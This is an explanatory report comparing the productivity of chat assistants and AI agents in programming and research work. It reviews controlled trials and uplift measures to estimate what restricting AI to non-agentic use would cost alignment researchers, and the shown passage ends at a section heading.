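# Chat assistants and AI agents in research work: the productivity gap and what giving up agents would cost alignment research

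## What separates a chat assistant from an agent, and how a productivity gap is measured

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Much of the daily work resembles other machine-learning research, with people writing code, training or probing models, and interpreting the results. AI tools now help with all of this. Some only answer questions, while others edit files and run programs themselves.

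The difference matters for safety because an AI that cannot act has fewer direct ways to cause harm. Some proposals would therefore impose a non-agentic restriction, a rule or design that lets an AI answer questions but not act through tools. One example is Scientist AI, a design by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. How much output alignment researchers would lose under such a restriction depends on which steps an agent does for them and on what counts as output.

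### One experiment, done two ways

A chat assistant is an AI that replies in text, while the person copies, runs and checks what it proposes. An agent takes a goal, works on it with tools such as a code editor or a shell (a program that accepts typed commands), and uses the results to continue. Either can use the same language model. The model only produces text, so to make an agent, developers add software that repeatedly runs some of that text as commands and returns the output to the model.

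A small research task might be to test whether a change to a training script lowers a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, published a minimal setup for such experiments called autoresearch. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes how an agent in this setup modifies training code, runs an experiment of fixed length, keeps or discards the change, and repeats this unattended overnight. The task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) allow changes only to train.py and give each run five minutes of training. The score is bits per byte on held-out text, and lower is better. The change can be as small as raising a single setting of the training algorithm from 0.95 to 0.97, as an agent did in one edit that *Beneath the Diff* (2026) reproduces.

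With a chat assistant, the researcher pastes the script into a chat window and asks for an idea. The assistant proposes the new setting and writes the line. The researcher copies it into train.py, starts the run and waits. If the run crashes, the researcher finds the error message, pastes it into the chat, applies the suggested fix and starts again. After a five-minute run, the researcher compares the new number with the old one and keeps the change or undoes it. The researcher has to repeat this process for every further idea.

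With an agent, the researcher writes the instructions once. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), which applies a similar loop to medical AI, spells them out. The agent edits the script, runs it, sends the output to a log file, and searches the log for the score. If it finds no score, the run has crashed, so the agent reads the last 50 lines of the log and tries to fix the problem. It keeps a change if it helps and otherwise resets the code. Until it reaches a set number of rounds, the agent is not allowed to stop and ask the human whether to continue.

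| Step | With a chat assistant | With an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the question and the score | Researcher | Researcher |
| Suggest a change | Researcher or assistant | Agent |
| Write the code | Assistant | Agent |
| Put the code into the file | Researcher | Agent |
| Start the run | Researcher | Agent |
| Read the error after a crash | Researcher finds and pastes it, assistant interprets it | Agent |
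| Fix and retry | Assistant writes the fix, researcher applies it and reruns | Agent |
| Compare scores, keep or undo | Researcher | Agent |
| Decide what the result means | Researcher | Researcher |

Chat assistants and agents both write code, but an agent also handles the steps between one piece of code and the next. Here, those steps determine how fast the work goes. At five minutes per run, an agent can complete at most 96 experiments in eight unattended hours. A researcher using a chat assistant would have to be at the keyboard for each one.

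People working on ordinary software divide the labour similarly. In *Code with Me or for Me?*, Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues (2025) watched 20 students solve programming problems with GitHub Copilot, which at the time gave them code suggestions and chat, and with the agent OpenHands. With Copilot, the students set up the software environment themselves and always ran the code by hand; one spent about eight minutes on setup. With the agent, they hardly mentioned setup and put most of their effort into overseeing its work during debugging.

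The training task favors the agent, though, because runs are short, mistakes are easy to undo, and researchers can tell from a single number whether a change helped. An alignment researcher who wants to know whether a model is concealing something rarely has such a number, and would have to look at the results more often.

### From autocomplete to autonomous agents

Chat assistants and agents are two parts of a longer scale, which Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) trace through the history of programming tools in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. Autocomplete, which suggests the next lines as the developer types, came first. Chatbots followed, and developers typically copied and pasted the code from them. Next came interactive agents (the paper's "sync agents"), which work in the user's own environment while the user follows and steers. An interactive agent edits several files, runs tests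 and revises its work, and the developer reviews and approves the changes. An autonomous agent (the paper's "async agent") receives a task and returns a finished result, often a pull request, which is a package of code changes ready for review.

*Athanor* (2026) shows how autonomously agents can now work. Its agents train language models, and one of them set up a program to monitor the training log and wake it when a given event appeared. Twelve hours into the work, a test result woke it. The agent wrote a short program to compare the model's answers before training with those after 25 steps and flag repetitive ones. It then read the training software's source code, rewrote one part, and trained with the new version.

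A non-agentic restriction would draw the line on this scale between chat assistants and interactive agents. An agent that asks permission before every command would still be ruled out, because it acts through tools once the user agrees.

A single product name can cover tools at different points on the scale. GitHub uses the name Copilot for inline suggestions and chat, which it lists as "assistive" features, and for an agent mode, a command-line tool and a cloud agent, which it lists as "agentic" ones. The help page for the code editor Cursor's *Agent mode* also describes an Ask mode, which explores code but cannot edit it. Ask mode is a borderline case because a restriction on agents might or might not count searching a person's files as acting. Users can also switch from an assistant to an agent within one session. Cursor's release note *CLI Agent Modes and Cloud Handoff* explains how to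 pass a local conversation to a cloud agent that keeps running while the user is away.

As a result, researchers classify the same products differently. Chen and colleagues counted Cursor as a copilot in 2025, while Demirer and colleagues call it an interactive agent. Demirer and colleagues add that Claude Code and Codex, coding tools from Anthropic and OpenAI, can work either interactively or autonomously. So a study that records only which product someone used may not show whether an AI acted for them.

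### Faster work and more valuable work

Uplift is output with an AI tool divided by output without it, for the same person and period. An uplift of 1.5 means 50% more output. It is hard to decide what to count as output. Anthropic's staff reportedly now merge eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job.

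Two measures of uplift recur in the evidence. Speed uplift is how many times longer the tasks done with AI would have taken without it. Value uplift is how many times more valuable a person's total work is with AI. The two differ because people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster, and value uplift accounts for that change.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, works through a simple case in a May note on task substitution. An engineer writes documents and pull requests. Without AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five; with AI, each takes one hour. The value of the work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests, so a large number of one is worth little without the other. Over ten hours without AI, the best mix is five documents and one pull request, for a value of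 about 2.24. With AI, it is five of each, for a value of 5. The second mix would have taken 30 hours without AI, so speed uplift is 3. Value uplift is only 5 divided by 2.24, or about 2.24. If the engineer had kept the old mix, AI would have cut the time from ten hours to six, an uplift of 1.67 on the old tasks.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the general version. For each task, let *a* be the hours it takes without AI and *b* the hours with AI. Let *x* be how many times the person did it before AI arrived, and *y* how many times afterwards. Summing over all tasks, with *V* for the value of the whole bundle:

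- uplift on old tasks = Σ *ax* / Σ *bx*
- value uplift = *V*(*y*) / *V*(*x*)
- speed uplift = Σ *ay* / Σ *by*

Value uplift provably lies between the other two if people choose the most valuable mix of tasks open to them and doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. These conditions hold only roughly for real workers. METR warns that people divide their time according to the uplift they perceive, and the order could reverse if they misjudge it badly enough.

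Speed uplift and value uplift differ most when people use AI for work they would never have done by hand, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". Suppose that an hour of experiments yields one unit of value and that a researcher used to spend all 40 hours of the week on them. The researcher then gets an agent that builds data dashboards quickly but doesn't help with experiments. The researcher now runs experiments for 30 hours and spends the other ten on dashboards that would have taken 90 hours by hand and are worth 14 units. The week's tasks would have taken 120 hours without AI, so speed uplift is 3. Value rises from 40 to 44 units, an uplift of 1.1. In METR's 2026 survey of technical workers, which also uses dashboards as its example, respondents reported a median speed gain of 3x but median value gains of 1.4x to 2x.

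The productivity gap is uplift with agents divided by uplift with chat assistants. If chat assistants multiplied a researcher's output by 1.25 and agents multiplied it by 1.5, the gap would be 1.2. Giving up agents would then reduce current output by 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17%. Output without AI cancels out of the gap, so an experiment can measure it by comparing the two tools directly, without anyone working unaided.

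Dividing uplifts from separate studies is riskier because most chatbot trials used older models than most agent trials did, so the ratio would include progress in the models as well as the effect of letting them act. The ratio also depends on whether uplift is measured in speed or in value. Agents probably create more Cadillac tasks than chat assistants do, because they make more kinds of work quick enough to be worth doing, in which case the gap in speed would overstate the gap in value.

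### Whose minutes count

Active time is the minutes the person spends working. Elapsed time runs from start to finish and includes waiting for the AI. With a chat assistant the two are usually close, since little happens unless the person is doing something. With an agent they can differ a lot. Chen and colleagues found that participants who solved their task spent an average of 25.1 minutes with Copilot and 12.5 minutes of their own time with the agent. Adding the agent's working time brought the second figure to about 27.9 minutes. The agent therefore roughly halved active time but slightly increased elapsed time.

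Which figure matters depends on what the researcher can do during the wait. The participants had only one task at a time, so they wasted the minutes they saved, but a researcher with a paper to write could use them. In machine-learning work, much of the waiting is for the training run itself, which takes five minutes whether a researcher or an agent starts it. When computing power is the scarce resource, saving the researcher's time produces more results only if the researcher has other useful work to do.

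Time per task is nearly meaningless when a researcher runs several agents at once. Suppose a task takes 40 minutes by hand, or 60 minutes with an agent, including ten minutes of the researcher's own work. A trial that timed tasks one at a time would record a slowdown. But a researcher who ran three agents in parallel, starting them one after another, would finish three tasks in about 80 minutes, compared with two hours by hand. Adding up the start-to-finish times would give three hours, because the tasks overlap.

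This problem has already affected METR's trials with software developers. In a February update, METR (2026) reports that some participants struggled to say how long a task took because they had worked on something unrelated while the agent ran. METR considers its time measurements unreliable for developers who use several agents at once.

METR (2026) instead measures active time per day, using coding sessions by seven of its own staff. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts those in which the person typed a message. Each window counts once, however many sessions were open. Staff who ran more agents in parallel showed larger time savings, which suggests that trials with one task at a time understate what agents can do. But the extra tasks may also have been less valuable. The most useful measure is therefore valuable output over a fixed period, such as a month, because even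 an accurate count of minutes doesn't measure the value of the work.

### The ideal experiment

A clean experiment to measure the gap would give the same researchers the same model and the same tasks, and vary only whether the model could use tools. It would randomize who had tool access and when. Judges would then rate the quality of the research without knowing whether the model had tool access.

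Each condition rules out another explanation for the gap. Chen and colleagues fixed the model inside their agent but let participants choose among several models in Copilot's chat, so part of the difference they found could come from the choice of model. Without random assignment, people would give agents the tasks that suit agents. Blind judging matters because the finished work may differ in quality as well as in how long it took. Some developers in METR's trial said they wrote different amounts of documentation and tests depending on whether they could use AI.

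If experimenters give researchers the same tasks, those tasks should be whole research questions, with weeks to work on each and freedom in how to approach it. If they fix every small step instead, researchers cannot shift towards work the tool makes easier or run several agents in parallel, and the trial misses much of what agents change.

Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) tested parts of this design in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*. They gave six models 40 statistical programming tasks and varied how far each model could act. Success rose from 84% when the model only wrote the code to 97% when it could run the code, revise it and decide when to stop. Letting the chatbot revise its script achieved most of that gain, which suggests that a restricted tool might keep part of the benefit. But no researchers took part. If a person had run the script and pasted back the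 error, the plain chatbot might have scored higher, but the study could not measure how much of that person's time this would take.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes an experiment in which five researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 papers. Each researcher worked on ten papers, five by hand and five with an agent, and each paper was attempted at least once each way. This balance helps keep differences in paper difficulty or researcher speed from being mistaken for an effect of the agent. Replacing the manual condition with a chat assistant running the same model as the agent would make this a test of the productivity gap, at least for reproducing known results.

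Extending it to original research would be expensive. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run trials of this kind, and lists shared task libraries and versioned evaluation infrastructure among the emerging remedies for their difficulties. Neither remedy helps much with sample size. A trial of short tasks can collect dozens of observations from one person, while a trial of month-long research questions would collect about a dozen per person in a year.

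## Experiments that compare chat assistants with agents directly

The experiments that come closest to directly comparing chat assistants with agents in research use programming tasks that last minutes rather than research questions that last weeks. Little other evidence separates the two kinds of tool. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews the economic literature on AI and productivity and finds no study that distinguishes agentic from conversational use in observational data. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) points out that developers in METR's 2025 trial used an agent interactively, but that trial compared AI with no AI.

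### Time saved and tasks completed

Chen and colleagues compared GitHub Copilot with OpenHands in a study of 20 students in April and May 2025. All the students already used Copilot at least once a week, none had used a coding agent before, and 60% had three to five years of professional programming experience. Each student spent 40 minutes with each tool, in random order, on tasks of the same type. Some students collected data from the web and analysed it, while others added features to existing software or fixed bugs in it. The researchers took the tasks from test sets for AI agents and chose ones that existing agents had failed to solve alone. OpenHands ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which students could also choose in Copilot's chat, along with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini.

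The students solved 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, with standard errors of 11 and 10 percentage points (p = 0.02). Those standard errors are consistent with one attempt per student with each tool, which would mean 12 correct solutions with the agent and five with Copilot. The success rate was 2.4 times as high with the agent, but with so few successes, a rough 95% interval for that ratio runs from just above 1 to about 5.6.

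The time results are harder to interpret. The agent halved active time and left elapsed time about the same, but those averages exclude failed attempts. They also cover different tasks, because students solved the two data-analysis problems only with the agent. If everyone who failed used the full 40 minutes, the Copilot sessions took about 145 minutes per correct solution and the agent sessions about 55. On that assumption, students were 2.7 times as productive per elapsed minute with the agent, although the agent looks slightly slower when only successes are counted.

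Chen and colleagues also measured active time differently for the two tools. For Copilot, they counted the whole session. For the agent, they counted only the time from when it stopped working to when it started again after the student's reply. They therefore didn't count time spent watching the agent work, though at least one student did watch, complaining of "just kind of sitting there". If all the students had watched closely throughout and that time had been counted, the successful agent users would have saved no active time.

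Three of the four authors list an affiliation with All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands. Their choices could have favored the agent, since some of the tasks came from SWE-bench, a software benchmark on which OpenHands ranked among the leading open-source agents. But the students knew Copilot well and had not used OpenHands before, which could have favored Copilot. The paper also reports results unfavorable to OpenHands. Students still leaned towards Copilot for future work, although they found the agent less mentally demanding and felt that it let them do things they could not do before.

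Appelt and Glauben (2026), in *From Assistants to Agents*, made a tighter comparison between two modes of one product: Copilot Ask, which answers questions inside the code editor, and Copilot Agent. A non-agentic restriction would remove roughly this choice. They gave 24 developers tasks in an unfamiliar codebase. Mean completion time was 61.7% lower with the agent, so tasks took about 2.6 times as long with the assistant. Scores on the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on perceived workload, were 57.4% lower with the agent. The code was not significantly more correct, though a sample of 24 can reveal only large differences.

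If completion time here was measured from start to finish, as it normally is, the agent also saved elapsed time, unlike in the successful sessions with OpenHands. The kind of task may explain some of the difference. Newcomers to a codebase have to find the relevant files and work out how they fit together, and an agent can search the code much faster than a person can read it.

An agent's speed is less useful if it makes more mistakes. *Beyond Chat and Clicks* (2026) tested help with complicated visual interfaces, including DataVoyager, a tool for exploring data. People worked either with a chat assistant or with DOMSTEER, an agent that guides them by changing the interface on the screen. An autonomous agent also attempted the same tasks alone. Tasks took an average of 241.5 seconds with the chat assistant, 1.3 times as long as the 181.7 seconds with DOMSTEER. The autonomous agent was faster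 than both, but it completed only 79.2% of tasks correctly, compared with 91.7% for people with the chat assistant, so its error rate was 2.5 times theirs. People with DOMSTEER, where the AI acted and a person stayed involved, were the most accurate, completing 100% of tasks correctly.

The results convert into productivity gaps as follows. A figure above 1 favors the agent.

| Experiment | Measure | Chat assistant | Agent | Gap |
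|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Tasks solved within 40 minutes | 25% | 60% | 2.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | Active minutes, correct solutions only | 25.1 | 12.5 | 2.0 |
| Chen and colleagues | Elapsed minutes, correct solutions only | 25.1 | 27.9 | 0.9 |
| Chen and colleagues | Elapsed minutes per correct solution, if failures took 40 minutes | 145 | 55 | 2.7 |
| Appelt and Glauben | Completion time (chat assistant = 100) | 100 | 38.3 | 2.6 |
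| *Beyond Chat and Clicks* | Seconds per task, DOMSTEER as the agent | 241.5 | 181.7 | 1.3 |

One experiment with 20 people can support a gap anywhere from 0.9 to 2.7. The active-time figure of 2.0 suits researchers who can do other work while they wait. For other researchers, elapsed time, including failures, is the better guide.

The ratio of success rates needs more caution because it depends heavily on task difficulty. It is close to 1 when both tools solve nearly everything, however much effort the agent saves, and it can be very large when the chat assistant almost never succeeds. In the statistical programming tests by Galiani and colleagues, the plain chatbot already succeeded 84% of the time, and the same calculation gives only 1.15. The 2.4 from the OpenHands experiment partly reflects the choice of difficult problems and a 40-minute limit. Many of the Copilot users might have finished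 if they had been given a whole afternoon.

These figures cover only the programming or data work that the experimenters set, so they don't measure the gap in overall research output. If such work takes 40% of a researcher's week and an agent halves that time, the same output takes 80% of the week. The overall productivity gap is then a factor of 1.25, provided that the hours saved are as productive as the rest.

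### What people understand afterwards

Appelt and Glauben saw the developers in their study go from actively collaborating to passively supervising when they used the agent, and warn that skills could erode. In the OpenHands experiment, 55% of students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, though this preference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). One student said that Copilot's bad code and errors helped them follow the changes. A researcher who has not followed the changes may miss that a script evaluates the wrong version of a model, or trains on the test data.

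A 2026 experiment with 54 computer science students measured understanding directly. The students came from two US colleges, ranged from undergraduates to doctoral students, and had been coding for about five years on average. Each used either an agent or a chatbot to build a website for zic-zac-zoe, a variant of tic-tac-toe played on a five-by-five board. The two groups had similar scores on a test of background knowledge. Both tools ran on GPT-4.1, so differences between models cannot explain the results. The agent edited the students' files through Aider, an open-source coding tool.

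The chatbot, however, was far weaker than an ordinary chat assistant, and it could not see the students' code. The experimenters describe it as limited to generic snippets of five lines or fewer, but they instructed it to give at most three lines, and not to debug code that students pasted in or point out errors. A normal chat assistant would have written the whole game on request and corrected it when it failed. Five students tried to talk the chatbot out of its restrictions.

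The agent users finished faster and met more of the 15 criteria for the website. The size of their advantage is weak evidence of what a restriction to non-agentic AI would do, because most of what the chatbot refused to do requires no tools. The experiment is closer to a comparison between having an AI write the code and writing it oneself with a reference book.

After the task, students answered 12 questions about their own code without being able to open it. Cohen's *d* expresses the difference between the groups in standard deviations, and values above 0.8 usually count as large.

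| Question | Agent users correct | Chatbot users correct | Cohen's *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which names and identifiers appear in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.59 |
| Which of these two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | 1.87 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.83 |
| What would happen if this line changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.03 |

Averaged over the four types of question, agent users scored about 67% and chatbot users 84%. By far the largest difference was in recognising their own code, where guessing would score 50%. That is partly a test of memory, and people remember what they typed themselves. It also matters little to someone checking an experiment whether a loop runs over rows or single squares if both versions give the same result. It is more worrying that agent users answered wrongly more than a third of the time when asked what a central part of their own program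 did. But they predicted the effects of a change as well as chatbot users did, and that ability is probably the most useful one for catching mistakes.

The experimenters then gave everyone 20 minutes to add three features to their website, with only the restricted chatbot to help. Students who had built the site with the agent did no worse, scoring an estimated 4 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval from 16 points lower to 24 points higher. A statistical breakdown suggests that the agent's better starting code raised scores by about 18 points, while weaker understanding lowered them by about 20. This breakdown is only suggestive, because the experimenters could assign students to tools but not to levels of understanding.

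This is a fairly strong reply to the worry about comprehension. The experimenters took the agent away and asked the students for more work on code they had barely read, which should have been the worst case for the agent group. Most people would still have the agent when they returned to the code. But the interval is wide enough that a real loss is still possible, and the follow-up came straight after the first task, on a small program. A research codebase grows for months, and each change that nobody understood makes the next one harder to judge. People also go back to code that agents wrote. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of 508 agent-generated files in which humans made 83.2% of all commits (recorded changes).

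Chat assistants can reduce understanding too, so restricting agents would recover only part of the lost understanding. Anthropic's *AI assistance coding skills* describes an experiment in which 52 mostly junior engineers wrote two features with an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant took about as long as those without one, but scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with about 65% for those without. Engineers who mostly let the assistant write or debug the code scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or more.

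Similarly, people feel less ownership of their code as agents become more autonomous, according to research by Seo and colleagues cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*. But their sense of ownership is already low with chat. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who worked with ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted their own, compared with 80.8% for students who had only Google.

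Agent users can make the same kind of choice. In the website experiment, the seven agent users who reviewed and accepted changes file by file averaged 78% on the comprehension questions, while the six who accepted edits automatically averaged 62%. The file-by-file group had somewhat stronger backgrounds, but the pattern held after the experimenters adjusted for this. That group still scored below the chatbot group's average, so reading an agent's code may not fully replace writing it.

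Researchers can use some of the time they save to do that reading. At the rate Appelt and Glauben measured, a task that takes an hour with Copilot Ask takes 23 minutes with Copilot Agent, so a developer could study the result for another 37 minutes before losing the advantage. A few minutes would be enough for a plotting script or a one-off data conversion. A careful researcher might use most of the 37 minutes on the code that computes a paper's main result, and the gap on that part of the work would shrink towards 1. The comprehension loss is therefore a reason to expect a smaller gap than the raw times suggest, and a much smaller one where mistakes would have serious consequences. It does not show that researchers would do better without agents, because they can choose how closely to read each piece of code. They may choose badly, though, since students in the website experiment knew that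 they understood less with the agent and still preferred it.

### From short programming tasks to research

None of these experiments asked researchers to do research. The closest participants were 11 doctoral students among the 59 people the website experiment originally recruited, and they built a game. The samples are also too small to show whether experienced people gain more or less than beginners. One hint comes from the website experiment, where students with more background knowledge did better on the first task with the chatbot, but nearly everyone scored well with the agent. If that holds more widely, the gap between chatbot and agent on routine work would be smaller for experts than for novices, because experts lose less when they have to write the code themselves.

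The short tasks could understate or overstate the gap on longer projects. If carrying code and error messages to and from a chat assistant takes two minutes per run, it adds six minutes to a task with three runs and 100 minutes to a project with 50. An agent removes nearly all of this work, so the active time it saves should grow with the length of the project, as long as it keeps working toward the right goal. But an agent that misunderstands the goal at the start can waste far more time on a long project than on a short one, and it is more likely to misunderstand when important information isn't written down. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* describes a study of 19 developers using Cursor, in which the main barrier to using the agent well was its lack of such tacit knowledge. Research groups have a lot of this knowledge, such as which results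 nobody trusts and why an earlier approach failed.

The models are also old: Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 both date from early 2025. Newer agents can keep a training project going for many hours, as those in *Athanor* did, which should widen the gap on long tasks. But better models also help chat users. If the first version of a script usually runs, users have fewer errors to copy back into the chat, so the gap could narrow on short tasks.

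Checking is the other large difference between these experiments and research work. The experimenters could score the work against tests or a list of requirements written in advance. Researchers seldom have an answer key, and must spend their own time deciding whether to believe a result. Chen and colleagues suspect that checking takes longer with agents than with copilots, though they could not measure this with their design. Even if checking takes the same time with both, it narrows the relative gap. Adding 15 minutes of checking to each of their active-time figures gives 40.1 minutes with Copilot and 27.5 with the agent, which reduces the ratio from 2.0 to about 1.5. If only the agent's work needed the extra 15 minutes, the ratio would be 0.9, and Copilot would be slightly faster.

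## Trials that compare working with AI to working without it

Many more experiments compare people who have AI with people who have none. Some follow professionals through their own work for weeks or months, which is closer to research than a 40-minute exercise. But they don't assign some people a chat assistant and others an agent, which is the comparison that matters for a non-agentic restriction. Their results can still put an upper limit on the productivity gap between chat assistants and agents, as long as it is clear which tools people used and which people and tasks dropped out.

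### The early Copilot trials

The first trials tested GitHub Copilot when it only suggested code as developers typed. In May and June 2022, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server and offered 45 of them Copilot (*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, 2023). The program had to pass 12 tests, and the programmers earned more if they finished sooner. In each group, 35 people finished. They took an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 minutes without it, a reduction of 55.8% (95% interval 21% to 89%). Copilot users were about 2.3 times as fast, but the task was a small, standard program of a kind that probably appeared many times in the model's training data.

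Gains were smaller when people did their ordinary jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave a random group of developers earlier access to Copilot. Those who used it completed 26% more pull requests per week, with a standard error of 10 percentage points. Since 30–40% of developers never tried the tool, the 26% is an estimate for users, not for everyone with access. At Microsoft, the gains went mainly to recent hires and junior staff. Pull requests are also an imperfect measure of productivity, because a developer who splits one change into two pull requests appears twice as productive.

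The difference between the two results fits a wider pattern. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) combined 14 studies of programmers' productivity with and without AI. The average effect was 0.33 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but it was 0.73 in laboratory studies, 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects. Only the laboratory figure differed significantly from zero. The studies vary so much that the usual formula gives a plausible range of −0.7 to 1.4 for the result of a new one. Because the settings differ so much, the average is weak evidence of how AI would affect an alignment researcher's productivity.

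The Copilot trials tested autocomplete, which is neither a chat assistant nor an agent, so they are mostly useful as a warning about method. They show that the choice of task and outcome measure can change the measured uplift by more than any plausible difference between tools.

### METR's trial with experienced developers

METR designed its 2025 trial to avoid both problems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

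Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs or adding features, each taking about two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on it. Because the tasks were listed before the coin flip, the result could not be inflated by developers splitting up their work more when they used AI. Developers could use any tools they liked, or none, on tasks where AI was allowed, and could still use search engines and ordinary autocomplete on the rest. METR paid them $150 an hour, and they reported their own working time, including time spent on changes that reviewers asked for.

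They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To allow for differences in difficulty, Becker and colleagues fitted the equation

log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F*

where *T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The change in time due to AI is then e^β − 1. Negative values mean that AI made people faster, and positive values mean that it made them slower.

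Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, with an interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Machine-learning researchers who made forecasts for the study expected a 38% reduction, and economists expected 39%.

The slowdown does not seem to come from the way METR measured time. Becker and colleagues found a slowdown of 25% using the length of the developers' screen recordings, and 24% using self-reported times on the same tasks. A simple ratio of average times gives 34%, because the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder. But the confidence interval for the main estimate comes close to zero, and 16 developers are a small sample. It is safer to conclude that AI did not speed these developers up than that it slowed them by a fifth.

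### How much of the work used an agent

The developers mainly used Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Cursor offered autocomplete, a chat mode and an agent mode that could search and edit files and run commands. When AI was allowed, developers used the agent in 55% of tasks, chat in 48% and autocomplete in the vast majority. The 55% includes Composer, an editing feature that did not always work as an agent, so the agent's true share may be lower.

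The two percentages add up to more than 100, so some tasks involved both tools. In 44 screen recordings of work with AI allowed, developers prompted no AI in 16.4%. If that share held for all the tasks, developers used both chat and the agent in at least 19% of them, and the agent without Cursor's chat in at most about 36%. The trial therefore measured the effect of a mix of tools. Its results are some evidence about the interactive agents of early 2025, but not about autonomous agents.

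The 19% average slowdown is compatible with very different effects of the agent. Assuming all tasks would have taken equally long without AI, tasks done with the agent could have taken 35% longer while AI made no difference to the others. Or the agent could have saved 10% of the time on the tasks where it was used, while the others took 54% longer. The second case seems unlikely, since developers can give up quickly on an unhelpful chat answer or suggestion. So the trial is some evidence that agents were not helping much in this setting. Comparing tasks with and without the agent would not settle the question, because developers chose their tools after seeing the task and may have used the agent on the ones that gave them trouble.

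### Why AI did not help

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer on the other nine. The five likely causes are the developers' optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, the unreliability of the AI's output, and unwritten knowledge about the projects.

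The developers' optimism about AI helps explain why they lost time. They could ignore AI whenever it didn't help, so having permission to use it should not have slowed them down if they had judged it correctly. Instead, they kept using it on tasks where it slowed them down. AI did not slow them down on the third of tasks where they forecast the largest savings, so they ranked the tasks fairly well even though they misjudged the average.

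The developers had so little to gain from AI because they were already familiar with the work. AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew well. One developer who had never used Git hooks, which run scripts automatically at certain steps, thought that AI had saved three hours. Another said of a specialised part of the code that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me." Similarly, less experienced programmers gained more in both of the early Copilot trials.

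Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings, in steps of about ten seconds, to see how developers spent their time, and analysed the 84 hours that passed their checks. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, 4% waiting for the AI, and additional time writing prompts. They also spent more time idle. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and all reported having to modify its code. The labels come mostly from shorter recordings, so these results may not hold for long tasks.

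The developers may have gained something from the extra time they spent when working with AI. They wrote 47% more code per forecast hour with AI, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16), and more code is not necessarily better. Some said that the work felt easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. If they did more on each task, or finished less tired, the 19% slowdown overstates the disadvantage of working with AI. Practice could also have mattered. The one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked faster with AI, but one person is too few to tell whether practice or talent was the reason.

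The slowdown probably wasn't caused by differences in editors, unfinished tasks or forbidden AI use. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24% slower with it, and those who completed all their assigned tasks were 21% slower. Labellers found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.

Only some of these conditions apply to alignment research. Much research code is small, new and written for one experiment, and Becker and colleagues would expect AI to help most with code like this. Researchers also often work with unfamiliar libraries. But they too rely on knowledge that nobody has written down, and checking an AI's work still takes time in a small codebase.

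The slowdown in METR's trial is unusual in the wider literature. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund, 2026) reviewed 45 papers on AI coding assistants. Of the 167 results it collected from papers that studied productivity explicitly, 63% were positive and 10% negative. Among results based on people's perceptions, 71% were positive, compared with 55% of those based on objective measures. METR's trial found the same difference within one group of people, who felt faster but were measurably slower. The freelancers in the web server trial instead underestimated their gain, guessing that Copilot had raised their productivity by 35%, which was less than the measured increase.

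Counting positive results doesn't show which studies to trust. Wittig and colleagues don't combine the effect sizes because the measures differ too much, and they note that studies seldom discuss what else might explain their results. Of the 44 possible influences they found across the literature, 21 appear only in the METR paper. Its negative result therefore deserves more weight than it would get in a simple count of mostly positive results, at least for experts working on mature code with the tools of early 2025.

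### The follow-up, and the work that went missing

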